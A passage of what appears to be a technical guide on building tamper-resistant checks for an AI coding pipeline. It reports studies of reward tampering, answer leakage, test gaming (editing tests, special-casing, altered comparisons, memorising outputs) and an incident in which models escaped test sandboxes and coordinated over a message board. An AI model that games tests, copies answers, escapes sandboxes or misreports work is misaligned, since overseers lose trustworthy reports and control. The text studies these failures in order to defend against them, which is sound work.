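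The team tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe separately. REALab stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent had to collect small apples and then unlock a room containing a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

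| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

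Most of the improvement came from using approval, before any decoupling. An agent that learned from approval did not seek future chances to tamper, though it took those it met on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradient, which like Q-learning is a standard learning method, the tampering rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

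The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every tampering episode by a different agent, but the agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. A support company that penalises known tricks could have the same problem.

These are old results from small agents in a game, and the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human reviewer would be less reliable, particularly since under decoupling the reviewer has to judge a plan whose effects nobody observes. *MONA* (2025) describes a later, related method that also restricts the agent's planning and relies on an overseer's approval to account for the future. It does not sample the judged action separately. Neither full decoupled approval nor the counterfactual oracle, described below, seems to have been tested on language-model agents in published work.

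For the ticket pipeline, the company could have the orchestrator draw two plans for each kind of complaint, carry out one and send the other to a reviewer. This would help the company choose between plans, but it would not provide a safe stopping rule. Suppose the pass mark in the example above is 8. Neither plan deserves to pass, but whenever the tampering plan runs, a query about the honest plan scores 15 and a query about the tampering plan scores 11. The loop therefore stops with a false pass, even though the ranking is correct.

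The guarantee also holds only if tampering raises all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If a pipeline persuades the reviewer that generous credits are good service, it raises the scores of credit plans in particular, and decoupling does not cancel that gain.

### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the outcomes they predict. If the ticket pipeline warns that a tax change will confuse customers, the company may explain the change in advance and prevent the complaints. A check that compared the warning with the number of complaints would then mark the warning wrong. A forecast can also come true because people believed it.

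Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by scoring only answers that nobody reads:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether people will see it.
3. If they will, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.
4. If they won't, an automatic validator waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.

If *F* is the outcome and *o* is the answer, the score could be −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle maximises its expected score by giving the outcome it would expect if nobody read its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it receives no reward when someone reads the answer.

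In their experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the unread predictions but not on the others. It had learned to predict the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast, so its forecasts would be wrong if published.

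The design requires a lot of data. If the company hides 1% of 10,000 forecasts, it gets 100 scored cases and must use the other 9,900 unscored. If 80 of the 100 are right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and a kind of error that affects one forecast in a hundred has a 37% chance of not appearing among the scored cases. Hiding 10% gives 1,000 scored cases and a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the company loses the use of 1,000 forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model that the system uses for planning. No real answers are wasted, but the result depends on that model's accuracy.

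The method works better when the pipeline gives advice than when it acts. The company could have the pipeline forecast which tickets customers will reopen, and sometimes hide the forecast from the staff handling those tickets. But the company can't hide a reply from a customer and still learn whether the reply solved the problem. The company also needs to protect the validator from the pipeline, for example by using a separate grading environment.

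### When effects carry over

All of these designs are weaker when one episode affects the next. A customer who received a credit in March may expect another in April. If the company draws a new comparison group for each ticket, that customer may reach a human in April, get no credit and leave a poor rating, which makes the pipeline look better. Assigning each customer to one group for the whole trial prevents this, although customers can still tell each other what they received. The company should then count customers instead of tickets when it calculates the margin of error, which will usually be wider.

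REALab also allows lasting corruption, since moving one of the two blocks distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later one. Decoupled approval can cope with a permanent shift if it raises all scores equally. A lasting change in what the supervisor wants is more serious. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games because that makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy. Later approval would favour more games, however independently the assistant drew its queries.

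Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding a counterfactual oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. An orchestrator that automatically retries when an answer doesn't arrive would repeat the question without anyone noticing, so the company must configure it to treat a hidden answer as final.

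The design also assumes that the oracle optimizes only for its current episode. A replanning pipeline that remembers earlier rounds and pursues one goal through all 20 rounds breaks that assumption. In round 3, it could give staff advice that makes complaints more predictable, and so score better on a hidden forecast in round 12. Clearing its memory between rounds would make this harder but would also remove much of what it needs to replan.

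## Keeping the answers out of the pipeline's sight

A separate grading environment stops the worker agents from changing the 400 expected invoices. But the company sent the originals to customers, so its billing database and email archive probably contain the same totals. An agent that finds them there can still write a program that looks up the answers instead of calculating them.

What counts as an answer depends on the purpose of the check. A benchmark measures whether an agent can solve a problem, so access to a known solution spoils the measurement. The company only wants a working program, so it loses nothing if a worker finds and reuses a correct sales-tax module from an abandoned rewrite. But copying the expected invoices would pass the check without producing a working program. Most measurements of leaked answers come from benchmarks, so they include some copying that a company would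 welcome.

### Project history and leftover files

Programmers usually keep a project in a version-control system such as Git, which stores the project's past versions. Many coding benchmarks take a bug that a public project has since fixed and give the agent the version from just before the fix. If the benchmark's makers copy the project's full history, the copy includes the fix.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a program for removing dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related problem. The agent searched the program's history for it, found a change almost identical to the one it needed, and followed it nearly line for line. Le and colleagues point out that a developer would have done the same. An instruction not to cheat would therefore probably have made no difference.

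They close this leak by deleting the history and starting a new one that contains only the current version. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed only the versions that came after the task's starting point. This leaves the agent a record of why the older code looks as it does, but when a bug has come back, an older version may already contain the repair. At the invoicing company, somebody may have stored the expected invoices in the project and later deleted them. An agent could still recover them from an old version, so the company has its own reason to start a fresh history.

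Answers also turn up in ordinary files. In an early version of their test system, Le and colleagues ran the agent with administrator rights so that builds would not fail, and told it to consult a folder of task details that also contained the developers' repair. The agent's first six actions all involved that folder, and its changes matched the repair exactly. It needed only permission to read the folder, not administrator rights. CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, made a similar mistake when it left the solution to a hacking exercise in a configuration file, where agents found it.

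Le and colleagues now copy only approved inputs into a separate folder before the agent starts. This is safer than deleding known answers from a full copy, because overlooked files stay out by default. A search can catch some of the answers that still get in. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes an automatic search for leaks in a run's files, model calls and event logs. This deliberately oversensitive search raised 348 alarms across seven tasks, and human review found no real leak among them. The invoicing company could search the workers' environment for some of the exact expected totals, though this would miss totals in scanned documents.

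### Names, requests and the public web

Even in a clean environment, a task's name can lead an agent to an answer stored elsewhere. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes search results that show a benchmark's name or a question number in the web address. These clues may lead the agent to search for the benchmark instead of the subject, even before it opens a page.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a subtler case from tests at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. An agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using the copy of the program already on the machine. The bug did not appear because that copy included the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

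Neutral identifiers remove the easiest of these clues. The company should label its test orders with random codes, because an agent could use the real order numbers to search the billing database. A customer's name and a date may identify an order just as well, so the company could also replace the names and have the old program reprint the expected invoices. AppSci-Bench also requires a check before scored runs that the agent does not recognise the benchmark its task came from.

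The request may contain the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of one agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, in which 32.67% of the agent's apparent successes involved a leaked solution. For example, a bug report may describe the right algorithm or link to the finished repair. The figure covers only one pairing of agent and model, so it does not show how common the problem is. The company should explain its tax rules in the request as fully as it can, but it should not also use any sample invoices in the request as tests.

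The public web is the largest store of answers for tasks based on public projects. In another of Le and colleagues' cases, the agent's first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, and the fourth fetched the developers' repair. CAISI allowed internet access during coding tests so that agents could install software packages, but OpenAI's o3 twice used it to read a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair.

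An agent whose search tool is turned off can still reach the web if it can make connections from the command line, so the restriction has to apply to the network. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed restricted access at the network level. Cursor's stricter test system blocks all connections except those to an approved list of package registries, the sites from which programmers download software libraries.

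Even a list this short can expose the answer. If the task is to repair a public library, the registry may offer the repaired version, and o3 could download it with a package manager. Jain calls the arrangement a "best-effort control". A company can do better by downloading the packages it needs, checking them, and serving the agents that fixed set from its own machine.

### How far scores fall

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of project history alone. They ran 17 models without internet access on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks drawn from real software projects. The agents had the same program files in both conditions, but in one they could also reach later versions. Jain tested the combined effect of blocking both project history and the web on the same benchmark.

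| Model | Access closed | Score before | Score after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | Later history | 57.75% | 43.39% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later history | 57.45% | 50.58% | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Later history | 59.90% | 56.58% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Later history | 54.00% | 54.50% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Composer 2.5 | History and web | 74.7% | 54.0% | Jain |
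| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | History and web | 87.1% | 73.0% | Jain |

Four of the 17 models in the history experiment lost more than three points, and the other 13 changed by less than two. A small change may only mean that a model did not consult the history. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.40% with the later history available and 49.68% without it. When Gupta and colleagues left the history in place and told the model to consult it before every edit, the score rose to 66.81%. An orchestrator might well give its workers the same instruction after a few failed rounds, since it is ordinary advice for a programmer.

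Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in Jain's study. Cursor has little reason to exaggerate a bad result for its own model, which makes the finding more credible. But it does have an interest in the general conclusion, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, as the better alternative.

Jain also had a language model review all 731 Opus 4.8 Max transcripts with the pass/fail results hidden. The review found that the agent had located the repair on the public web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the repair in 63% of successful runs, which is about 55 of every 100 tasks attempted. Yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed both routes. Opus could apparently have solved most of those tasks unaided, so the transcripts are a much better measure of how often an agent copies than the fall in score.

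NIST's CAISI found far less copying in its own records. Models successfully looked up answers in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. These were older models, none later than GPT-5. Age does seem to matter, since Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point even with both routes closed. But the same model lost almost seven points in the history experiment. The difference may arise because Gupta and colleagues' software encourages models to use their tools more, though nobody has tested this.

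Prompts have some effect. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. A pipeline that sends its workers back as many as 20 times gives them much the same instruction.

### Tasks already solved in public

Cursor's figure of 57% for web lookups is much higher than BenchShield's figure of 2% for blocking the network, partly because Cursor counted runs while Zheng and colleagues counted task packages.

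The more important reason is probably where the tasks came from. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that public projects have already made, so a finished answer to each one is likely to be online. But the exploits in BenchShield's collection are mostly local. They include reading protected data inside simulated mailboxes and similar services, which blocking the web does not prevent.

An exception in the same collection supports this explanation. In one task, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and submitted groupings based on them. The verifier gave full marks both to this agent and to another that had done the work honestly, so only a record of where each answer came from could distinguish the two submissions.

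*GameLogicBench* (2026) compared open and closed networks on tasks drawn from existing game projects. With the network open, four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code, and all four solved more tasks than with it closed. *VEX-Bench* (2026) leaves web access open. Agents judge whether known software vulnerabilities are exploitable, and security experts wrote the answers by hand without publishing them. As long as those answers stay private, an agent can read about a vulnerability online but can't look up the verdict.

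Nobody has published the company's expected invoices, so blocking the public web would do little to stop its agents from copying them, though more of the solution may be online if the old program was adapted from a public one. The company's internal network is a bigger risk, especially the billing database.

### When the seal fails

These closures can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark they were taking.

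Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The agents were therefore trying to do more than get the answers, and separate sandboxes had not stopped them from communicating.

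The incident is weak evidence of how often an invoicing agent would attempt anything similar, because it involved highly capable models working with reduced safeguards on tests of hacking ability. It does show that an evaluator can wrongly believe an environment is sealed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several indications that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

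OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists tighter network controls, regular automated security tests and better monitoring among its remedies. The invoicing company should enforce its approved list on a machine that the agents do not control, and log every connection that the machine refuses. Repeated requests to the billing database are worth investigating even if the machine refused them all.

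### What honest work loses

Agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that installing software packages was the most common use in its tests, and that agents on hacking tasks also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline, but to allow package installation and access to approved sites in cybersecurity tests.

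Strict rules can cause good work to be marked as failed. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids agents from retrieving web content or looking through the project's history, and acknowledges that they may lose access to images and pages linked in a bug report. Where it cannot disable the history commands, it marks a successful run as failed if the transcript contains one, even if the agent only wanted to understand an old design choice. Le and colleagues add that agents can appear less capable than they are if they lack permission to install what a build needs.

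For the same reason, the drops in Jain's scores may partly reflect lost help as well as lost answers. The invoicing company can separate the two effects with a small trial. It would invent a set of orders, have the old program produce the expected invoices on the grading machine, and keep no other copy. The agents would then do the same work with open and with restricted access, in a workspace without the old program. Because there would be no stored answers to find, a lower pass rate under restricted access would estimate how much the restrictions hinder honest work.

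## Choosing which tests the pipeline may see

Even after the company removes stored answers from the workers' environment, the 400 tests still contain the expected invoices, and the company has so far let its agents read all of them. This was reasonable because a failed test shows a programmer what to fix. But reading the tests also lets the pipeline foresee how its work will be checked, so the company has to decide how much foresight to accept in return for that help.

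A pipeline's designers can let agents read and edit the tests, or only read them. They can also hide the tests, so that agents work from the written request alone. Or they can split them, so that agents use the visible tests as they work, and the work must pass the held-out tests to be accepted.

### Tests that contradict the request

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared editable, read-only and hidden tests on coding tasks that no honest agent can pass. They built these tasks from the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench by changing the tests in one of two ways. If the request implies that a function should turn 2 into 4, a "one-off" change replaces the expected output with 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds another that requires 5 for the same input.

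A language model wrote the changed tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran each test against the original repair and the unrepaired program, and discarded any test that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The researchers ended up with 349 software tasks and 103 contest problems, each in both versions. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them to prioritize the request over the tests and not to edit them. The agents could submit up to 10 times, with feedback on failed tests, and any pass counted as cheating.

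The invoicing company could create such a contradiction by accident. Suppose the old program charged the wrong tax rate on three of the archived orders. It would still pass all 400 tests, because the expected invoices came from that program and contain the same mistakes. A new program that followed the company's written tax rules would fail three tests. Because the company requires 400 passes, any program that met the requirement would have to break the tax rules on those three orders.

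GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. GPT-5 also cheated on 54% of the conflicting software tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025, so the size of the effects is a better guide to current models than the rates.

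Some of these passes are open repairs of the kind Phan and colleagues warned about. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly, noticed that one test made no sense, reversed that test, and reported the change in its summary. The invoicing company would want to hear about such an error, but it should still not let a worker correct it, because a worker that can correct a wrong total can also change a right one.

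### What changes when agents lose access

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheated passes into four kinds:

- editing the tests;
- changing how the program compares values, so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one;
- keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the same input can produce different answers;
- special-casing, in which the program recognises a test and returns what it expects.

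Of the four kinds of cheating, only editing the tests requires write access. In the read-only condition, the researchers undid any edits before scoring. This kept the tests useful for honest work and was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing. On the conflicting software tasks, editing accounted for more than 79% of the passes that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got by cheating. On the same tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds more than 14% of the time, and on the one-off tasks OpenAI's models mostly cheated by special-casing. A company that relies on file permissions would therefore get much more protection with some models than with others.

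Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to near zero. It also lowered the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks.

| Arrangement | Gaming that remains possible | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | All four kinds | Full use of the tests |
| Read-only | Altered comparisons, stored records, special-casing | Close to editable |
| Hidden | Very little on contradictory tests | Fewer passes on solvable tasks |
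| Split | Fitting to the visible tests, which held-out tests can expose | Use of the visible tests only |

The near-zero rate for hidden tests is partly a result of the method. To pass a contradictory test, an agent has to produce one particular wrong answer, and it can hardly aim for that answer without seeing the test. The few remaining passes came mostly from programs written broadly enough to accommodate unexpected tests. The result therefore shows that hiding tests prevents agents from targeting them, but not that it makes agents more honest or that hidden tests produce almost no false passes in ordinary use. Even if the company hid all 400 tests, the foreign-currency rounding error would still get through.

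Honest performance falls, probably because the agents lose both a way to find their own mistakes and details that appear only in the tests. For example, an archived invoice shows whether the program prints a discount as a negative number or in brackets. The company can recover some of this loss by putting such details in the request.

The grading procedure described earlier blocks two of the kinds of cheating that are still possible when tests are read-only. The verifier compares printed invoices in its own process, so the program cannot change the comparison. If the verifier also starts the program afresh for each order and keeps no files between orders, the program cannot use information from earlier calls. Special-casing is still possible, and permissions and containers cannot prevent it while the agents can read every test, so the company needs tests that the agents have not seen.

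### Prompts, repeated feedback and an option to stop

Before hiding any tests, the company can reword its request. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting contest problems, and each told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest prompt also asked it to pass every test. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not tailor the code to pass that test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the original problems did not change significantly.

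Wording mattered much less on the larger software tasks, which are much closer to the invoicing job than contest problems are. Replacing the strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's false-pass rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The strict wording is worth using, but even with it, more than half of GPT-5's attempts ended in a false pass.

Repeated feedback makes gaming somewhat more common. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often a job contains a faulty test. If the share of such jobs is *p*, feedback adds 3(1 − *p*) points of good passes and 5*p* points of false ones. Suppose a false pass does ten times as much harm as a good pass does good. Feedback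 then stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 6%. (Some of the extra passes on the original tasks may also have involved cheating, which would lower the threshold.)

A large job can easily exceed 6%. If each of the 400 expected invoices has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. The company also allows 20 rounds, twice as many as the agents had in the experiment.

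One transcript in the conference version of *ImpossibleBench* shows how repeated failure can lead an agent to work around a contradictory test. GPT-5 had to add a feature to a web framework, and one test required a value to equal two different strings. The agent noticed the contradiction, cited its instructions, and submitted correct code without touching the test, but scored zero. The prompt had told it to stop, but the loop kept returning its work as a failure. After five failed attempts with the correct solution, it passed by changing how the value was compared.

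Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, perhaps because that model tends to try to repair faulty tests, though the experiment does not establish the reason.

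The invoicing company should build this option into the loop. A worker that thinks a test is wrong would name the test and the rule in the request that it contradicts. The loop would pause without recording a pass, and a person would look at the archived order. If the expected invoice is wrong, the company corrects its own copy and the work resumes; if not, the worker gets an explanation. Each dispute takes someone a few minutes, which is a small burden compared with sending out invoices that repeat an old tax error. Because the option works so unevenly across models, the company should also try it on its chosen model with a few deliberately wrong tests.

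### How far visible tests overstate the work

A stop option deals with faulty tests, but even if every test is correct, a program can pass the ones its authors have seen and fail on other orders. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 tasks in which agents build a whole system. The tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

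Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine the same features. In a database task, for example, visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test requires all three in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. A reference program passes both sets, so the tests are satisfiable. The measure is

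```
gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate
```

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between an agent's scores on visible and held-out tests the reward hacking gap. In about 2,000 runs with several coding agents, visible scores were nearly always close to the maximum, while held-out scores varied widely. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods that controlled how the agent revised its work.

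The average gap grew with the length of the reference program, and the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the company cannot use this trend to predict the gap for its own program. Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

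More search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and with Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The worst gaps persisted and often grew. Results also depended on which agent was paired with which search method. Always keeping the version with the best visible score gave Codex its largest gap, but it gave OpenCode, an open-source agent, a higher held-out score than exploring several branches did.

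Search can make results worse, as it did in a run where an agent worked on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form the machine can execute. At one point the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a program that stored the outputs for the visible tests, and this passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method selected the second program because it ranked programs by their visible scores. The invoicing loop would also select such a program if it kept whichever version passed the most of the 400 tests.

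### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap reflects gaming because the held-out tests add no requirements. The specification already demands that the features work together, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The gap therefore shows that the program falls short of the specification, but not that the agent took a shortcut. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an agent can fail at it without gaming the tests.

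A simple model shows how large the gap could be even if no agent games the tests. Suppose each feature works correctly in 95% of the situations where a test uses it, and failures are independent. The program then passes 95% of the single-feature tests. A test that combines four features passes only if all four work, which happens 81% of the time, so the gap is 14 points. With ten features per test, the pass rate falls to 60% and the gap grows to 35 points. If larger programs have more features that must work together, the gap will grow with program size for the same reason.

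Several of the findings fit this explanation. The researchers inspected the generated programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the problems came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap mainly measures the ability to build a coherent system. In one database run, the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate.

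In another experiment, agents could see combined tests. On the database task, adding these tests to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work once the visible tests required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The database result is the best evidence that agents sometimes build only what the visible tests check. The other results suggest that the combinations were simply hard.

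So the gap is a reasonable estimate of how much a visible score overstates the quality of the work, but a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. The invoicing company needs the first number more, because a wrong bill is equally wrong whatever caused it. But the cause affects what the company should do next. An agent that cannot combine discounts with tax may need a better model or a smaller task, while one that memorises invoices needs less access to them.

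The published gap combines two kinds of failure, which a better experiment would separate by also holding out some single-feature tests. If a program passes the visible tests of the sales tax but fails the unseen ones, its author has fitted it to the visible tests. If it passes both sets and fails only when the order also includes a discount, the features do not work together.

### When held-out tests add little

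In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues judged held-out tests less favourably. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and randomly held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10. The agents did not know about the held-out cases and had ten minutes for each problem. In nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

Three commercial coding agents produced 14 programs that passed all the visible cases but failed at least one held-out case. Seven were cases of gaming, three used a rule of thumb that happened to work on the visible cases, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Treating every such failure as gaming would have been wrong for at least four of the 14 programs.

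Held-out cases also missed three of Claude Code's bad programs, which used rules of thumb that passed every visible and held-out test but did not solve the problem in general. In other runs the agent hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. A detector that flags only programs with a gap between visible and held-out results would overlook those runs. The omission matters to a researcher counting attempts, but not to the invoicing company, whose check would have rejected those programs anyway.

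The model judge, GPT-5, did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. But the comparison of judges rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and reviewers may have missed others because they looked mainly at runs that a detector had flagged.

Held-out tests look better in the same data when the goal is to decide whether to accept a program. On the problems with sound tests, only one run that involved gaming passed every test, and its program was correct even though the agent had edited the test script. Held-out tests therefore rejected every wrong program that came from hard-coding or tampering, although the judge was better at recognising such programs. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter because they cost less than a judge and persuasive text in the submitted code cannot affect their results.

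### Why the three benchmarks differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks measured different things. Zhong and colleagues counted passes that were possible only by violating the request. Zhao and colleagues measured how much scores on visible tests exceed scores on held-out tests, whatever the reason. Gabor and colleagues asked whether held-out tests help identify gaming when a judge is already reading the code. A held-out test can be nearly useless for helping that judge identify gaming and still keep a bad program from passing.

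This also explains why stronger models look worse on one benchmark and better on another. No agent can honestly pass an impossible task, so extra ability can only help it get around the test. When agents build a whole database, extra ability helps them make the parts work together, and the gap shrinks.

If researchers hold out a random 30% of a contest problem's test cases, those cases will resemble the other 70%, so a program that handles the visible cases will usually handle the rest. If the original set leaves out some kind of input, the held-out cases will probably leave it out too. SpecBench's held-out tests differ from the visible ones by design, so they can expose failures that a random draw would miss. They are also harder, which inflates the gap between visible and held-out scores.

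The judge probably did well because contest solutions are short programs with one purpose, and a model can read all of the code. When Zhong and colleagues tested judges on their own transcripts, the judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the software tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had changed its correct code to match a faulty test and described this as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. The invoicing program is much more like the software tasks, so the company should give held-out tests more weight than *EvilGenie* alone would suggest and treat a model judge as one of several checks.

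Size doesn't affect cheating uniformly. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy software tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because an agent has to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut through it. Thaman found that agents cheated more on tasks that were harder to solve honestly, but those tasks came with a ready shortcut.

### A split for the invoicing program

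The company first lists the features that affect an invoice: sales tax, discounts, part shipments, credit notes, tax exemptions, late fees and foreign currency. It then labels each of the 400 archived orders with the features that order uses. Suppose 260 orders use one feature and 140 combine two or more.

The labels show that none of the 400 tests has an order in a foreign currency, so no division of them could reveal the rounding error. The company therefore invents 40 foreign orders and runs the old program on the grading machine to print their invoices. Ten of these orders are otherwise plain, and 30 also involve discounts, exemptions or other features. A person checks the invoices against the written rules, since the old program may also have errors. The company now has 270 single-feature tests and 170 combined ones, which it divides as follows, with some foreign orders in each group.

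| Group | Tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, single feature | 200 | Guide the work on each feature |
| Visible, combined | 50 | Show the agents that features must work together |
| Held-out, single feature | 70 | Reveal fitting to the visible tests |
| Held-out, combined | 120 | Decide whether the whole program works |

The company includes the 50 visible combined tests because such tests closed most of the gap in SpecBench's database result. It withholds most combinations because a worker could memorise any it sees. For example, one visible test might apply a discount to a taxed order, and another might convert a taxed order into euros. A held-out test would then use a discounted order in euros with one tax-exempt item.

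Every held-out test must follow from the request. If the request doesn't specify whether the discount comes before or after tax, a worker can reasonably choose either, and a test that expects one order would reject good work that uses the other. Someone should therefore match the expected invoice in each of the 190 held-out tests to the rules that determine it. This review can also catch old tax errors like the three in the earlier example. The agents can't dispute faulty held-out tests, as they can visible ones, because they never see them.

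The request should also tell the workers that one order may combine any of the features. SpecBench's specifications include a similar warning, which does not reveal any answers.

In each round, the verifier runs the 250 visible tests and returns the failures to the orchestrator. When all 250 pass, it runs the 190 held-out tests, and the company accepts the program only if those pass too. The verifier should not return the held-out failures to the orchestrator, because that would make those tests visible. Even reporting only whether the program passed makes the held-out tests a slightly weaker check each time.

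A person reads the pattern of failures. Suppose the program passes all 250 visible tests, 69 of the 70 held-out single-feature tests and 84 of the 120 combined ones. Its features work individually on new orders but often fail in combination, and the company can ask for the calculation to be redesigned without revealing which orders failed. If the program instead passes only 42 of the 70 single-feature tests, it fails on many simple orders that its authors have not seen. That suggests the code contains memorised invoices or rules that fit only the visible orders, and someone should read it before the pipeline gets another round.

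## Rotating tests and limiting what each verdict reveals

The invoicing company's agents cannot read the 190 held-out tests, but every time the verifier runs them, a bad program gets another chance to pass by luck. Each verdict may also reveal to the pipeline some of what the tests contain. The company can limit how often it uses a held-out set, report less about each result, and replace the set before repeated use makes its results unreliable.

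### Passing by luck

Suppose a new program would get 2% of future invoices wrong. If the held-out orders are a fair sample of future orders and the errors fall on them independently, the program's chance of passing all 190 tests is 0.98^190, or about 2%. The company might accept that risk for a single attempt. But if the pipeline submits 20 programs of this quality, each with different errors, the chance of at least one false pass is

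```
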